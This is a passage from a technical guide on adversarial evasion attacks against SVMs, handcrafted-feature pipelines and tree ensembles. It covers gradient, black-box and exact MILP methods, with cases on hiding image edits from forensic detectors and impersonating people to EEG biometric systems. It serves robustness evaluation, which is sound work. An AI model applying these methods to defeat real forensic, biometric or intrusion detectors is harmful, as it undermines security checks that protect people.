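| Linear | $x\cdot x_i$ | $x_i$ |
| Polynomial | $(x\cdot x_i+r)^p$ | $p\,(x\cdot x_i+r)^{p-1}x_i$ |
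| RBF | $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2)$ | $-2\gamma\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2)\,(x-x_i)$ |

With the linear kernel, the sum is the weight vector $w$. With the polynomial kernel, each support vector contributes a multiple of itself that depends on $x$. With the RBF kernel, each support vector contributes a vector that points from $x$ directly toward or away from it, and the length of this contribution falls off quickly at long range.

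The gradient of the whole objective with respect to the altered input $x'$ is

$$2(x'-x)+c\,y\,\nabla g(x')$$

while the penalty is positive, and only the first term once the penalty reaches zero. With the tanh variable, each component is then multiplied by the slope $2x'(1-x')$. A wrong sign or a missing factor is easy to overlook here, so it is worth comparing a few components with the change in the score after a tiny step in either direction.

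### The linear example again

The linear SVM with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$ gives the input $(3,2)$ a score of 12, and the exact L2 distance is 2.4. Suppose that the features have no limits and $\kappa=0$. The best direction is straight against $w$, and moving $s$ units that way lowers the score to $12-5s$. Up to the boundary, the objective is therefore

$$s^2+c\,(12-5s),$$

which is smallest at $s=2.5c$. With $c=0.5$, for example, the search settles at $s=1.25$, where the score is still 5.75 and the label hasn't changed. Any $c$ below 0.96 stops short of the boundary in this way. For any larger $c$, the objective falls all the way to the boundary and rises beyond it, so the minimum is on the boundary at 2.4.

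The threshold for $c$ is $2(y\,g(x)+\kappa)/\|w\|_2^2$, which varies with the input. For an input with a score of 2, it is only 0.16. The attack therefore has to search for $c$ separately for each input. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 10 leaves every label and distance unchanged but lowers a threshold of 0.96 to 0.096, so a search range that works for one SVM may be wrong for another.

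Like the closed-form perturbation, the minimum only touches the boundary. Adam's steps cross the boundary repeatedly, and the attack keeps the lowest-distance point it finds on the far side. A small positive $\kappa$ is a cleaner way to get past the boundary. With $\kappa=0.01$ the distance rises by only 0.002, while $\kappa=1$ raises it to 2.6.

### Flat scores and wrong directions

An RBF SVM can defeat this attack even when its boundary is close. Take a single feature and two support vectors, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2:

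$$g(x)=\exp(-\gamma x^2)-\exp(-\gamma(x-2)^2).$$

By symmetry the boundary is at $x=1$ for every $\gamma$, so an input at $x=0.5$ is always 0.5 away from it. But the gradient at that input is about $-1.1$ for $\gamma=1$ and $-1.4\times10^{-9}$ for $\gamma=100$. With $\gamma=100$, the score is almost zero at $x=0.5$ and stays almost zero until well past the boundary.

With $\gamma=1$, the attack reaches the boundary once $c$ exceeds about 0.7. With $\gamma=100$, gradient descent would need a $c$ of around $7\times10^{40}$, because the penalty has to outweigh the distance term all the way to the boundary, where the slope is weakest. (Carlini and Wagner suggest giving up when $c$ passes $10^{10}$ in their L0 attack.) Adam enlarges small gradients, but after the first tiny step the distance term is still far stronger than the penalty and pulls the input back. The attack therefore fails, and a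 careless evaluator would record the input as robust.

Gradient descent can also move the input away from the boundary. If the starting point is moved to $x=-0.5$, the boundary is 1.5 away on the right. With $\gamma=0.1$, the negative support vector at 2 affects the gradient enough that descent moves right. With $\gamma=1$, the positive support vector at 0 dominates the gradient, and descent moves left, away from both support vectors. The score then approaches zero but never becomes negative, and a larger $c$ only pushes the input further left. The direction of descent changes at $\gamma=\ln(5)/6\approx0.27$.

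### How success varies with gamma

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, derived the general formula for this switch and measured its effect on real data. They trained RBF SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits and attacked them with plain gradient descent on the score, counting an attack as successful if the label changed within 30 steps. The table shows their success rates for two of the pairs.

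| Attack | $\gamma=0.01$ | $\gamma=0.05$ | $\gamma=0.125$ | $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 into 2 | 100% | 100% | 36.3% | 1.5% |
| 2 into 1 | 94.1% | 17.0% | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| 3 into 4 | 100% | 53.4% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| 4 into 3 | 100% | 82.5% | 11.8% | 1.6% |

The accuracy of these SVMs on clean digits stayed between 98.6% and 99.8%, so an evaluator would see no sign of a problem in ordinary test results. The attack's success rate can drop abruptly as $\gamma$ increases. When the goal was to turn a 1 into a 2, it fell from 90.1% at $\gamma=0.1$ to 36.3% at $\gamma=0.125$. Han and Rubinstein found the same pattern on USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, and a more gradual decline on Spambase, a collection of emails. The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs.

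They scaled each step so that the most-changed feature moved by a set amount, however small the gradient was. The gradient's direction, rather than its size, therefore probably caused most of the failures.

They also proposed a way to predict low success rates before running an attack, using the share of support vectors whose nearest support vector of the other class is within $2/\sqrt\gamma$. For attacks turning a 3 into a 4, this share fell from 100% at $\gamma=0.025$ to 0.29% at $\gamma=0.125$, while the success rate fell from 94.5% to 14.8%. But the prediction is rough. For attacks turning a USPS 1 into a 0 at $\gamma=0.06$, the share was 98.3% but the success rate was only 8.0%.

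Han and Rubinstein describe a well-chosen $\gamma$ as protection against gradient-descent attacks. Their own remedy for the attacker shows how little it protects against a better attack. With several classes, they follow the gradient of the ratio $f_i/f_j$ between the top score and the runner-up, instead of the gradient of the top score alone:

$$\nabla\frac{f_i}{f_j}=\frac{f_j\nabla f_i-f_i\nabla f_j}{f_j^2}.$$

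Because $f_i$ is larger than $f_j$, the ratio gives extra weight to raising the rival's score. On ten-class MNIST with $\gamma=0.5$, the success rate rose from about 24% to 100%. The average L1 change was about 18, much the same as in the earlier successful attacks. The SVM's decision boundary had been close all along, but the earlier attack had usually failed to reach it.

On USPS, the remedy raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%. The runner-up's score was always negative there, which means that gradient descent on the ratio raises the true class's score along with the runner-up's. Negative scores for wrong classes are common in one-versus-rest SVMs. They are also why Han and Rubinstein rarely managed to turn other digits into a 0. Turning the digit into a 6 first and then into a 0 doubled the success rate.

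With two classes the ratio is always −1, so its gradient is zero. Han and Rubinstein therefore had no stronger attack to check the low success rates in the table, and those rates are weak evidence of how robust the two-class SVMs were. Carlini and Wagner's penalty is a difference between scores, and Han and Rubinstein say that a plain difference has the same flaw as the top score alone. They give no measurements for the difference, but the one-feature example shows that the flaw exists.

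### Rewriting the score

For RBF kernels there is a simple repair that also works with two classes. Collect the positive terms of the score in one sum, $S_+$, and the sizes of the negative terms in another, $S_-$, so that $g=S_+-S_-$. The offset $b$ goes into whichever sum matches its sign. The label changes where the sums are equal, which is also where their logarithms are equal, so the attacker can use $\log S_+-\log S_-$ as the score. In the one-feature example,

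$$\log S_+-\log S_-=-\gamma x^2+\gamma(x-2)^2=4\gamma(1-x).$$

This is a straight line that crosses zero at $x=1$. Descent now reaches the boundary from both 0.5 and −0.5 for any $\gamma$. Code should compute the logarithms directly from the exponents, because exponentials such as $e^{-1000}$ round to zero.

With many support vectors, the new score is no longer linear and may have poor local optima. It still has a slope in most regions where the ordinary score is flat, and it does not move the decision boundary. Because the scale of the scores changes, $\kappa$ and the search range for $c$ have to change too.

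### The 2013 attack and its density term

Biggio and colleagues had already run into flat scores in 2013 and dealt with them differently. Theirs is a fixed-budget attack, with $d_{\max}$ as the largest allowed distance from the original sample $x^0$. To the score they add a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples:

$$\min_x\ g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{legitimate}}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}.$$

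The sum estimates the density of legitimate samples around $x$. The bandwidth $h$ sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. At each step the attack moves a fixed distance against the gradient, returns to the edge of the budget if it has passed it, and stops when the objective no longer improves noticeably.

The term helps because $h$ is independent of the SVM's $\gamma$. In the one-feature example, if the sample at 2 is the only legitimate one, the Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-(x-2)^2)$ and $\lambda=1$, the term adds a slope of about $-0.32$ at $x=0.5$. This is enough to move the input to the right even when $\gamma=100$.

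Biggio and colleagues also included the term because a classifier's score is largely arbitrary far from the training data, so an attacker who works from a surrogate can't trust it there. The term steers the attack towards known legitimate samples, where the surrogate and the target are more likely to agree.

The term makes the attack's path less direct. In their PDF experiments, it made attacks on the linear SVM less successful at a given number of added keywords, because the plain gradient was already the best direction. Against the RBF SVM with $\gamma=1$, it raised the success rate markedly. They also showed the term's effect by altering one handwritten 3 so that a linear SVM would mistake it for a 7. Without the term, the altered image fooled the SVM but looked little like a 7. Adding the term made the score fall more slowly and turned the image into a visible mixture of the two digits.

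To measure the smallest distance, the evaluator should use the density term only to find a first input that evades the classifier, then drop the term and use a minimum-norm search to bring that input closer to the original.

### Restarts and other starting points

To avoid poor local solutions, Carlini and Wagner restart the search from random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Restarting works when the score has useful slopes nearby. In a flat region, the score is just as flat at most of the random starting points as it is at the original image.

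A training point from another class is often a better start. If the SVM classifies this point correctly, the line segment between it and the original input must cross a decision boundary, and bisection finds a crossing using only the SVM's predicted labels. In the one-feature example, bisection between 0.5 and 2 converges to $x=1$. With more features, the crossing is rarely the nearest one, but its distance from the original input is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest. Trying the nearest few training points from each other class takes little compute.

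Carlini and Wagner's attack can then try to shorten the distance from there. But if the score is flat on both sides of the boundary, the penalty is too weak to keep the input misclassified, and the distance term pulls it back to the original input. The logarithmic score often avoids this. An alternative is an attack that uses only labels, such as HopSkipJump, which starts from a misclassified point and moves along the boundary.

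A second SVM can also supply starting points. Han and Rubinstein trained five RBF SVMs on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Attacks they built on one SVM with the ratio method fooled another in 65% to 72% of cases. A surrogate with a smaller $\gamma$ than the target may be even more useful, because its gradients extend farther from the support vectors.

### Software

SecML, an open-source Python library, can run Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack directly on an RBF SVM. The attack code comes from another library, Foolbox, which users have to install along with PyTorch. SecML's tutorial trains a one-versus-rest SVM with $\gamma=50$ on three clusters of points with two features each. The attack moves one point by 0.149 to put it in a chosen class, after trying nine values of $c$ with 100 steps each. The tutorial doesn't check whether 0.149 is the smallest possible distance, although a fine grid search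 could do so with only two features.

SecML's SVM class builds on scikit-learn's one-versus-one SVC but trains multiclass models as one-versus-rest, as Biggio's *Source code for secml.ml.classifiers.sklearn.c_classifier_svm* shows. Version 0.13 added a separate one-versus-one class, according to SecML's *CHANGELOG* (2020). So an SVM trained in SecML and one trained in scikit-learn on the same data can be different classifiers with different distances.

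SecML-Torch is a newer library for evaluating PyTorch models. It has its own versions of three gradient attacks, one fixed-budget and two minimum-norm, and runs others through Foolbox and a second attack library. To use it on an SVM, the evaluator can rewrite the score as a short PyTorch function of the support vectors, their weights and the offset, and PyTorch computes the gradients automatically. This also gives the evaluator full control over the score, including the logarithmic version. Before attacking the rewritten SVM, the evaluator should check that it gives the same labels as the original on the whole test set.

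The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox works with scikit-learn models without modification. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) explains that the library's white-box attacks require a classifier to provide gradients. The library includes Carlini and Wagner's attack and HopSkipJump. Its current documentation page, *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn*, lists gradient functions for scikit-learn's SVC and LinearSVC but none for its decision trees. The latest release as of mid-2026 was version 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on the download tracker pepy.tech.

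The documentation describes the SVM's prediction only as an array with one column per class, and the SVM wrapper has no setting for choosing raw scores. An evaluator should therefore print a few predictions before running Carlini and Wagner's attack through the wrapper. If the columns hold probabilities, or a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, the attack is not using the SVM's raw scores, and its distances may be far too large.

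## Attacking through a handcrafted feature extractor

The attacks so far change the SVM's input vector. If that vector holds handcrafted features, a real attacker can't set it directly and has to change the photograph, recording or file instead. From here on, $x$ is the raw input again and $z=\phi(x)$ is the feature vector.

### Distances in feature space and in pixels

A feature vector that fools the SVM may not match any raw input. Suppose two features are the mean pixel value and the mean squared pixel value. An attack in feature space might produce a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.2. No image has these values, because the mean square is never below the square of the mean, here 0.25. LBP histograms have similar constraints. A pixel has code 255 when none of its neighbours is darker, so two adjacent pixels can both have that code only if they are equally bright. Chen, Tondi and colleagues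 (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, point out this problem for features used in image forensics. The problem does not arise for features that an attacker can convert back into pixels, such as the block coefficients in JPEG compression.

A small step in feature space can also require a large change to the input. The linear SVM from the earlier example has $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$. If the extractor multiplies the first raw value by 10 and the second by 0.1, the raw input $(0.3, 20)$ has features $(3,2)$. The smallest feature-space perturbation that reaches the boundary is $(-1.44,-1.92)$, with length 2.4. Producing it requires changing the raw input by $(-0.144,-19.2)$, a distance of 19.2. Lowering only the first raw value by 0.4 also reaches the boundary, so the feature-space solution changes the raw input about 48 times as much as necessary.

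Large changes to the input may also leave the features unchanged. Shuffling the time samples of a multichannel recording changes nearly every value, but the covariances between channels stay exactly the same.

An evaluator should therefore measure distortion in the space the attacker modifies, which for a photograph is pixels. A feature-space distance gives a lower bound on the pixel distance only if the extractor stretches distances by at most a known factor $K$. The bound is the feature distance divided by $K$. In the example, $K=10$, so the bound is 0.24, while the true distance is 0.40. LBP has no such factor, because an arbitrarily small change in pixel values can change its codes abruptly.

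### Extractors with usable gradients

Many extractors are differentiable almost everywhere. The attacker can then apply the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x\,g(\phi(x))=J(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z\,g(z),$$

where the Jacobian $J$ holds the slope of every feature with respect to every input value. In the example, $J^\top w=(30,\,0.4)$, which has length 30.0, and dividing the score of 12 by this length gives the correct distance of 0.40. Carlini and Wagner's attack works with this gradient as long as its distance term measures the change in $x$. If the evaluator rewrites the extractor in PyTorch along with the SVM's score, the software computes the product without ever storing $J$. HOG implementations vary in their details, so the rewritten extractor also needs checking against the original.

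In HOG, how useful the gradient is to an attacker depends on how each pixel votes for an edge direction. With soft binning, the pixel splits its vote between the two nearest bins. If the bins are 20° wide and centred at 10°, 30° and so on, an edge of strength 8 at 25° adds 6 to the 30° bin and 2 to the 10° bin. Rotating the edge by one degree moves 0.4 from one bin to the other, so the gradient reflects rotation. With hard binning, all 8 go to the 30° bin until the angle drops below 20°, when they all move to the 10° bin. The gradient then shows the attacker how to strengthen or weaken edges, but not how to rotate them.

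HOG's gradient is also undefined in a perfectly flat patch, because the edge strength there is the square root of zero, so the code needs a small constant under the root. The usual contrast normalisation clips large entries at 0.2, and no gradient passes through a clipped entry.

Spectral features have a similar problem. The power at a frequency is a squared quantity, so its gradient is zero when the signal has no energy at that frequency. A gradient attack that starts from the unaltered signal will therefore never add energy at that frequency. Adding faint random noise to the signal before the first step solves this.

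For covariance features, let $X$ be a recording with one row per sensor and one column for each of its $T$ time samples, and let $\Sigma=XX^\top/(T-1)$. If $G$ is the symmetric matrix of the score's slopes with respect to $\Sigma$, the gradient with respect to the recording is

$$\frac{2}{T-1}\,G\,X.$$

Some systems take the matrix logarithm of $\Sigma$ first, which replaces its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ by their logarithms. The gradient passes back through this step if the attacker writes it in the eigenvectors' coordinates and multiplies entry $(i,j)$ by

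$$\frac{\log\lambda_i-\log\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j},$$

or by $1/\lambda_i$ when the two eigenvalues are equal. Automatic differentiation through the eigenvectors themselves can fail when eigenvalues nearly coincide, because it divides by their difference.

### Thresholds and codebooks

The chain rule is no use for LBP. Consider this patch of grey levels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}52&61&70\\55&60&60\\48&57&66\end{pmatrix}$$

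Reading the neighbours clockwise from the top left and comparing each with the centre gives the bits 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Weighting these bits by 1, 2, 4, ..., 128 gives the code $2+4+8+16=30$. The bottom-left neighbour can rise from 48 to 59 without changing the code. Any neighbour that differs from the centre can change slightly in the same way, so the slope of the code with respect to a neighbour's grey level is zero except at a tie, where it is undefined.

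In this patch, the right neighbour and the centre are both 60. Lowering that neighbour by one level turns its bit, which is worth 8, from 1 to 0, and the code becomes 22. Raising the centre by one level does the same. Each pixel is the centre of one patch and a neighbour in eight others, so a change of one grey level can alter up to nine codes. If the attack stores pixels as floating-point numbers, lowering the right neighbour by a billionth flips the bit. An evaluator who doesn't restrict the attack to whole grey levels can therefore report near-zero distances that no stored image could have.

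One remedy is to compute the true features on the forward pass and pretend on the backward pass that the threshold was smooth. The literature calls this backward pass differentiable approximation. For LBP, the attacker replaces each bit by

$$q_p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g_p-g_c)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a width in grey levels. With $\tau=2$, the slope is 0.125 for the tied neighbour, 0.075 for the neighbour at 57 and 0.001 for the one at 48, so the gradient favours the bits that are cheapest to flip.

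It is tempting to put $q_p$ straight into the formula for the code and differentiate that, but the codes are only labels for histogram bins. Codes 127 and 128 are consecutive numbers yet differ in all eight bits. The attacker should instead spread each pixel over the bins, adding to bin $k$ the amount

$$\prod_{p=0}^{7}q_p^{\,b_p}\,(1-q_p)^{1-b_p},$$

where $b_p$ is bit $p$ of $k$. These amounts add up to 1 over the 256 bins.

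A bag of visual words needs the same treatment. This extractor represents many small patches of an image as vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest entry in a codebook, and counts the assignments. On the backward pass, the attacker can split each patch's count among the entries with weights proportional to $e^{-\beta r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance from the patch's vector to the entry.

If $\tau$ is too small, the gradient vanishes again. If it is too large, the attack follows the gradient partway towards flips that never happen. The attack should therefore check the true prediction at every step, and trying several values of $\tau$ can help.

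A linear SVM on raw LBP counts allows a more direct method. Moving a pixel from code 30 to code 22 changes the score by exactly $w_{22}-w_{30}$, so the attacker can calculate the effect of a one-level intensity change from the nine codes it affects, and repeatedly make the best change. This greedy search can still get stuck, because some bits flip only after several steps that have no effect on their own.

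### Searching without gradients

An attacker can also treat the extractor and classifier as a single black box and search over inputs. These searches differ mainly in whether they need the classifier's score or only its label. Another option is to craft the attack on a neural surrogate.

Finite-difference attacks, also called zeroth-order attacks, use the score to estimate the gradient. They raise and lower one input value by a small step $h$ and divide the difference in score by $2h$. This takes two evaluations per value, or 301,056 for one gradient on a 224 × 224 colour image. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) describes a version that changes a block of coordinates at a time and searches a smaller space, reducing the time for an attack on a 299 × 299 colour image to 20 minutes. Another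 version, based on natural evolution strategies, measures the score along random directions that change all the pixels at once. Its developers report that it needs 10 to 100 times fewer evaluations.

Hafemann and colleagues ruled out estimated gradients for their LBP features because the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. That is a good reason to avoid tiny steps, but larger steps can still work. If the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, the chance that an LBP bit equals 1 is

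$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g_p-g_c}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a smooth curve much like $q_p$. Random directions a few grey levels long therefore estimate a useful gradient of the smoothed score, though the estimate is noisy and may need many evaluations. The method also fails when the system rounds its scores so coarsely that small differences disappear.

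Simulated annealing also needs the score. It proposes a small random change and computes an energy, such as the score of the true class plus a penalty on distortion. The search keeps any change that lowers the energy, and keeps a change that raises it by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts high, which lets the search leave poor local solutions, and then falls. Hafemann and colleagues chose temperatures at which the search accepted about 95% of worsening steps at the start and under 5% at the end. They also found the distortion penalty necessary, because random changes accumulate. For example, 25 accepted steps, each with an RMSE of 2 grey levels, produce a total RMSE of about 10. On large images, most proposals barely affect the score, and where the score is flat the search moves at random.

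Boundary walking needs only the predicted label. It starts from an input that already has the wrong label, such as an image of another class, and tries to bring it closer to the original. Each step moves in a random direction at right angles to the line towards the original, then a little way along that line. If the label is still wrong, the search keeps the new point. The attacker can stop at any time and have a valid adversarial example, but stopping early leaves the distortion too high. The method also does badly when the wrong class occupies a small region, as when a system accepts only inputs that closely resemble one person's, because nearly every random step then leaves the region.

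Square Attack is a random search that needs the score and works within a fixed budget. Its $L_\infty$ version starts from vertical stripes in which every pixel changes by the full budget, up or down. It then picks squares at random, gives all the pixels in a square the same change, and keeps the square if the true class's lead falls. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Squares suit convolutional networks but not LBP, because a constant change inside a square preserves the order of the grey levels there and so restores the original codes except along the square's edges. A failure of Square Attack on LBP features is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Random changes to individual pixels suit these features better.

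### Pedestrian detection

*Adversarial Attacks On Computer Vision Algorithms Using Natural Perturbations* (Ramanathan, Pullum and colleagues, 2018) attacked the human detector in OpenCV, an open-source computer-vision library. The detector passes HOG features to a linear SVM. According to Hafemann and colleagues, the attack used simulated annealing on the pixels and chose which changes to accept based on the distance to the SVM's boundary. It found imperceptible noise that fooled the detector. Because the search stopped as soon as it crossed the boundary and did not penalize distortion, even less noise might have been enough.

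The detector also made errors when Ramanathan and colleagues added artificial fog using computer graphics methods. It was robust to most natural perturbations of this kind and failed on a small set, so a test on a few randomly chosen foggy images could easily miss the problem. *Integrating Symbolic and Statistical Methods for Testing Intelligent Systems* (2016) had already combined symbolic decision procedures with statistical tests and found that an OpenCV human detector could miss people in video frames that looked identical to the originals.

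### Hiding image manipulation

Forensic detectors look for traces of editing, and an attacker wants an edited image to pass as an original. *A gradient-based pixel-domain attack against SVM detection of global image manipulations* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on SVMs that use SPAM features. The SPAM extractor takes differences between neighbouring pixels, limits them to the range from −3 to 3, and counts how often each of the $7^3=343$ possible sequences of three differences occurs. It does this once for horizontal and vertical directions and once for diagonals, which gives 686 features.

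The attack estimates how the SVM's output responds to changes in the pixels, then follows this gradient only approximately so that every pixel stays at a whole grey level. *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors* (Tondi, 2018) found that rounding the finished image tended to cancel the perturbation in attacks on neural networks, and keeping to whole grey levels avoids this problem. The attack fooled detectors of histogram stretching, adaptive histogram equalisation (which boosts contrast region by region) and median filtering (which replaces each pixel by the median of its surroundings). It also worked when the attacker trained a separate SVM on different images.

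Chen and colleagues reported the distortion as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 50 to 70 decibels. For 8-bit images,

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}},$$

so this range corresponds to an RMSE between 0.81 and 0.08 grey levels. If every altered pixel changed by one level, the attack would have altered 65% of the pixels at 50 decibels and 0.65% at 70.

Chen and colleagues (2018) ran this attack and a feature-space attack on the same RBF SVMs. They trained each SVM on 1,400 original photographs and their edited versions, reduced to greyscale and a quarter of their size. The SVMs made no errors on 600 test images, but both attacks succeeded every time. The table converts the average distortions from decibels.

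| Edit to be hidden | Feature-space attack: change relative to the feature vector's length | Pixel attack: RMSE in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive histogram equalisation | 5% | 0.48 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 12% | 0.37 |
| Median filter, 5 × 5 | 11% | 0.37 |
| Median filter, 7 × 7 | 11% | 0.38 |

The detector of histogram equalisation looks the easiest to fool in feature space, but fooling it takes the most distortion in pixels. An evaluator who measured only feature distances would therefore rank the detectors in the wrong order for an attacker who edits images. The two columns come from different search algorithms, neither of which guarantees the smallest perturbation, so the searches may account for part of the reversal.

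These distortions put the images roughly on the SVM's decision boundary. To lower the SVM's estimated probability of manipulation from 50% to 10%, the pixel attack needed a 34% to 55% higher RMSE.

The main drawback of the pixel attack is that it is slow. It took about two hours per image on a four-core computer, so attacking all 600 test images once took more than a month. *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (2018) describes another slow attack on SPAM features, which needs no knowledge of the classifier. It makes small local changes to the edited image until its features are close to those of an unedited image, and it has to recompute the features at every step. The attacker usually doesn't need to match a whole feature vector, because crossing the decision boundary is enough.

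### Impersonation with brain recordings

Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, attacked systems that recognise people by their EEG, the electrical activity measured by electrodes on the scalp. The extractor computes the covariance matrix of a recording, takes its matrix logarithm and rescales the entries to form a vector of unit length. With 32 electrodes, this gives 528 features. A classifier for each enrolled person then accepts or rejects the recording. Tapal and Bagley tested linear SVMs and two simpler classifiers, including a nearest-centroid classifier that compares the features with the enrolled person's average.

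The attacker alters the raw signal of another person's recording, submits it under the enrolled person's name, and sees only whether the system accepts it. The main attack uses a bandit algorithm to choose among eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise, shuffling segments or mixing one electrode's signal into another's. The algorithm tries all the options and returns more often to those that work, with 1,000 attempts per session. Its reward is weighted 70% on acceptance and 30% on keeping the change small.

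Tapal and Bagley also trained two neural networks to generate perturbations, one from the accept-or-reject decisions and the other from a surrogate of the system. The table shows the results for the linear SVMs on six public datasets. The equal error rate is measured without an attack, at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. A rate of 50% is no better than chance.

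| Activity during recording | Equal error rate | Accepted, bandit attack | Accepted, generated perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a rapid stream of images or letters | 1.0–1.4% | 0.9–1.0% | 18.8–20.4% |
| Resting | 47–51% | 74–84% | 75–87% |
| Imagining hand movements | 0.6–0.8% | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0–2.4% |

The SVMs could hardly tell resting people apart even without an attack, so the high acceptance rates for resting recordings don't show that the attacks worked. Tapal and Bagley also measured how often the nearest-centroid classifier accepted another person's unaltered recording. It accepted 81% to 90% of these recordings, and the bandit's alterations lowered that rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. The success rate avoids this problem because it excludes inputs that the system already gets wrong.

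A system can look secure because the attack left out a preprocessing step. When the attacker rescaled recordings to the amplitude of the enrolled ones, the nearest-centroid systems for resting recordings accepted 48% of other people's recordings made during image or letter streams and 44% of those made during imagined movement. Without rescaling, both rates were zero.

On the image and letter streams, the generated perturbations evaded the SVMs about a fifth of the time, roughly twenty times as often as the bandit search, whose results alone would have made the SVMs look secure. The generated perturbations were large, at 32% to 48% of the original signal's magnitude, and their success varied widely between people. The bandit did better against the nearest-centroid classifier, with success rates of 13.5% and 16.2% on the two datasets, while the generators reached at most 2.9%.

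No search did well against the SVMs on imagined movement, but none used the extractor's gradient, which exists even with the matrix logarithm. Tapal and Bagley suggest a white-box attack as the next step. Until someone runs one, the low success rates for imagined movement apply only to attackers who can't see inside the system.

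## Attacking decision trees, forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers give a constant output within each region of the input space, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists and the Carlini-Wagner attack cannot run on them directly. The smallest successful perturbation is the shortest move into a region with a different label, which is hard to find when there are an enormous number of regions, as there can be. Here $x$ is again the vector that the classifier receives, so with handcrafted features the distances below are in feature space.

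### An example with three stumps

In this example, three stumps (decision trees with a single test) decide by majority vote. The first votes positive when $x_1$ is above 0.5, the second when $x_1$ is above 0.9, and the third when $x_2$ is above 0.3. All three vote negative on the input $(0.4, 0.2)$. The thresholds cut the plane into six boxes. The table shows the number of positive votes in each box, and the L2 distance from the input to each box with a positive majority.

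| | $x_1$ up to 0.5 | $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.9 | $x_1$ above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ above 0.3 | 1 vote | 2 votes, distance 0.14 | 3 votes, distance 0.51 |
| $x_2$ up to 0.3 | 0 votes (the input) | 1 vote | 2 votes, distance 0.50 |

The smallest change in L2 norm moves both features by 0.1 and has length 0.14. An attacker who wants to change as few features as possible would instead move $x_1$ alone by 0.5. As with the linear SVM, attack code has to add a small margin to cross the threshold.

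The Carlini-Wagner attack would not move from its starting point here, because the distance term and the penalty both have zero gradient there. Raising $c$ doesn't help, since it only multiplies the penalty's zero gradient. Estimating the gradient from small steps fails too, because any step shorter than 0.1 leaves all the votes unchanged.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested random forests and boosted trees on real phishing and network-intrusion data. A random forest scored 0.977 for robustness under ZOO, a finite-difference attack. After retraining on examples from Square Attack, the forest did better against Square Attack, but its ZOO score fell to 0.928. The higher initial score was due more to ZOO's inability to find a slope than to the forest's robustness.

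Attacks that use gradients from another model can still evade tree-based classifiers. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) examines intrusion detectors for the internal networks of cars. In isolated cases, attacks including projected gradient descent got more than 90% of malicious messages past a decision tree, a random forest or XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Extremely randomised trees were usually more robust.

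### A single tree

A single tree has only as many regions as leaves, so one can check them all. Each leaf corresponds to a box, whose limits come from the tests on the path to that leaf. If the box allows feature $t$ to range from $l_t$ to $r_t$, the attacker must change that feature by

$$\max(l_t-x_t,\ x_t-r_t,\ 0),$$

and the norm of these changes is the distance to the leaf. The smallest distance to a leaf with a different label is the exact answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, show that the whole calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

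In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) described an earlier, heuristic attack on single trees. On MNIST digits, its perturbations had an average L1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for their attacks on a neural network, logistic regression and a linear SVM. They had tuned those other attacks to a common size rather than the smallest that would work, and the tree attack had no setting for size, so the difference does not mean that the tree was ten times weaker.

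### The exact attack on an ensemble

In an ensemble, a region is the overlap of one leaf from each tree, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that even deciding whether an ensemble ever gives the other label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. The proof turns a logic puzzle with $m$ clauses into an ensemble. Each clause, such as "A or not B or C", becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and $-m$ if it is false. The total is positive only when every clause is true, so finding an input with a positive score solves the puzzle.

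Ensembles trained on real data may be easier than that, and Kantchelian and colleagues attack them with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial and open-source solvers exist for MILPs.

For the three stumps, let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ equal 1 when the altered input is below the thresholds 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The squared L2 distance is then linear in these variables, and the program is

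$$\min\ 0.26-0.01p_1-0.24p_2-0.01p_3\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_1\le p_2,\ \ p_1+p_2+p_3\le 1.$$

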